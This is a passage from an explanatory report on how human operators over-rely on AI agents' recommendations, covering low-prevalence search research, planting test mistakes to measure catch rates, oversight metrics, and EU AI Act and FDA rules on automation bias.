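In most of the experiments on explanations, the AI was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. Frequent errors make a study less expensive to run, because each one is a chance to measure overreliance. But they also give participants a good reason to stay alert, which an operator whose agent fails once in a hundred requests doesn't have.

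Psychologists have studied this problem with people who search for rare things, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches for a target that appeared in about half of displays with searches for one that appeared rarely, most often in 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, not significant). The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the analysis left out more than half of the eligible comparisons for missing data.

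A shift in the threshold alone can greatly increase the share of unsafe actions that people approve. In an experiment where half of the actions were unsafe, people shown Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement approved 24% of the unsafe actions and 86% of the legitimate ones. If the same people could tell the two apart equally well at work, but refused only 2% of legitimate actions because they had come to expect no trouble, they would approve 61% of the unsafe ones by the formula for d′.

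Training and experience don't stop people from missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, radiologists up to 30% and baggage screeners up to 95%.

Part of the trouble may be that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If that applies to approvals, a better-written rationale won't help much, because the operator isn't taking it in. Reliable automation probably encourages the same lapse. It seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, where people missed more hidden mistakes after a task that had gone smoothly.

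Reading a rationale differs from searching a picture, and the effect could be weaker in an office, where operators often never learn how a decision turned out. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count harmless items as targets. But a manager who approves 200 requests and receives no complaints may treat the lack of complaints as feedback.

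Participants in a trial therefore shouldn't learn the right answer after each decision unless they would at work. If the rarity of mistakes mostly moves the threshold, a comparison of two displays' d′ should also carry over to real use better than a figure such as "operators approved 24% of unsafe actions". A company can therefore include many mistakes in the main comparison, then have a smaller group work through a long queue in which 5% of requests are wrong, to see how far the threshold moves. At that rate, each person has to make 80 decisions to see four mistakes.

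### Planting mistakes in live work

Waiting for real mistakes is an impractical way to compare displays in service. If the AI's advice is wrong on 1% of requests, each condition needs 39,000 requests to yield 390 decisions made with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong on 0.1% of requests, each condition needs 390,000.

Airports solved a similar problem by planting false threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and, when the screener reports it, immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

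Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a rare T or O among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the real targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and revealed the answer after each. False alarms did not rise significantly. But when all the planted targets were of one kind, people became no better at finding the other. A company that plants only wrong recipients may therefore not help its operators notice wrong files.

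The students also saw many planted targets in the first experiment, where the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones. This raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%, and few companies would tolerate that much interruption. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also provides evidence against planting, reporting that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. A second person may therefore be the better choice where a mistake would be very serious.

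The stronger argument for planting mistakes is that it lets a company keep measuring how often operators catch errors. Suppose 40 operators each receive one planted mistake a week. After a 13-week quarter, the company has 520 results and knows the overall catch rate to within about 6 points, which is enough to notice a serious decline. But 13 results per operator are too few to judge individuals. An operator who caught 7 of 13 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so rankings based on these results would mostly reflect luck.

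The software must stop a planted action from taking effect even if the operator approves it. Operators should know that tests occur, though not when, and should see the correct answer soon after each one. The planted actions need to be replaced regularly with new ones drawn from recent incidents. Otherwise operators will learn to recognise the tests, and the catch rate will rise even if their judgement hasn't improved.

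### What to watch in ordinary use

Most companies know their override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, but this rate alone doesn't show how many of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Two operators might each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reject 100. One rejects 60 wrong recommendations and 40 correct ones. The other rejects 10 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, about what random rejection would produce.

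Splitting overrides by later outcome distinguishes the two managers, but outcomes are hard to obtain because nobody learns whether a rejected request would have worked out, and many wrong approvals are never discovered. A colleague should therefore judge a random sample of approved and rejected requests without seeing the original decision. In the first year of the earlier example, the manager approved 770 requests, 50 of them wrong, so an audit of 200 approvals would uncover about 13 mistakes. If only one approval in a thousand were wrong, the same audit would usually find none, and the company would have to rely on planted cases.

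The time an operator spends on the rationale is useful evidence mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves 120 words of reasons within five seconds has not read them, but someone who leaves the screen open for four minutes may not be reading either. Whether the operator opened the linked email or file is better evidence of checking.

In the largest recent study of how people question AI in everyday use, Biswas and Lin (November 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted those replies into accepting the answer, asking for evidence or confirmation, and disputing it. The last two categories made up 28.7% of the replies.

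Users varied widely around that average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that difference came from variation between conversations rather than from one doubt leading to another. An approval dashboard should show the spread across operators, because an overall override rate of 10% could mean that everyone rejects a few requests, or that two people check carefully and the rest approve everything.

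Reasoning traces had no consistent association with how people questioned the answers. In one collection, answers with a visible trace drew more disputes relative to requests for evidence, and in the other they drew fewer. Because the collections had different users and models, the effect of the traces can't be isolated in either one. A company that shows rationales only for certain tasks will have the same problem isolating their effect in its own logs. It can avoid this by leaving the rationale off a random tenth of its low-risk requests and continuing to compare them with those that include it.

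The transcripts also did not record clicks, so a user who silently checked a source and found it sound was counted as accepting the answer. Users who dispute an answer may be wrong to do so, and Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the questioning was justified, which an employer needs to know.

Rising approval with falling inspection is the classic warning sign, but it is ambiguous until the company adds the results of planted mistakes.

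| Approvals | Evidence opened | Planted mistakes caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Less often | Steady | The agent has improved, or checking has become quicker |
| Rising | Less often | Falling | Operators have stopped checking |
| Steady | As often | Falling | Operators are checking things that don't expose the mistakes |
| Falling | More often | Steady | The agent has got worse, or operators have become warier without judging better |

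The company should decide in advance how it will respond if the catch rate falls, such as by shortening queues, adding a second reviewer or withdrawing the rationale. It should also repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or rewords the rationale, since the earlier trial tested different text.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring but would not normally include an agent that emails a forecast. Under the Act's article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the Act calls automation bias.

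These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

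A display could probably meet the automation-bias clause without improving any decisions. The clause requires that operators can remain aware of the bias, and a provider might offer a training slide and a line reading "AI can make mistakes" as evidence. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed most of the hidden mistakes despite a warning about the automatic check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty will be hard to enforce, and that by concentrating on providers the Act neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The length of the office manager's queue, for example, is a working condition that a provider can't change.

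The duty to enable operators to monitor for anomalies has more substance, because a company can test whether operators notice them. A record of how many planted mistakes operators caught would be much better evidence that oversight works than a screenshot of the AI's displayed reasoning.

### What the American medical regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software that advises health professionals can fall outside device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

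The FDA recommends meeting that criterion by describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the software, which data the developer used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out what is unknown about the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected data. To avoid overload, it should present the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. The evidence on operators supports this advice, which is more specific than Article 14's clause on automation bias.

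The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 text adds time pressure and the level of automation to the factors the agency weighs under this criterion.

But the guidance, which is not binding, concerns whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they do so or then catch more mistakes. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study could review the AI's clinical reasons, but those reasons made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A display with the same effect could still meet the criterion. Conversely, a one-line warning that helps doctors in an emergency would fail it because they would not have time to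 review the basis.

A product that fails the criterion is not banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The rule therefore gives developers an incentive to make explanations look reviewable, since this can help their software avoid the scrutiny that might have shown whether the explanations work. A hospital that buys such software should ask the developer how often users accept right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation, and run its own trial if the developer doesn't have these figures.
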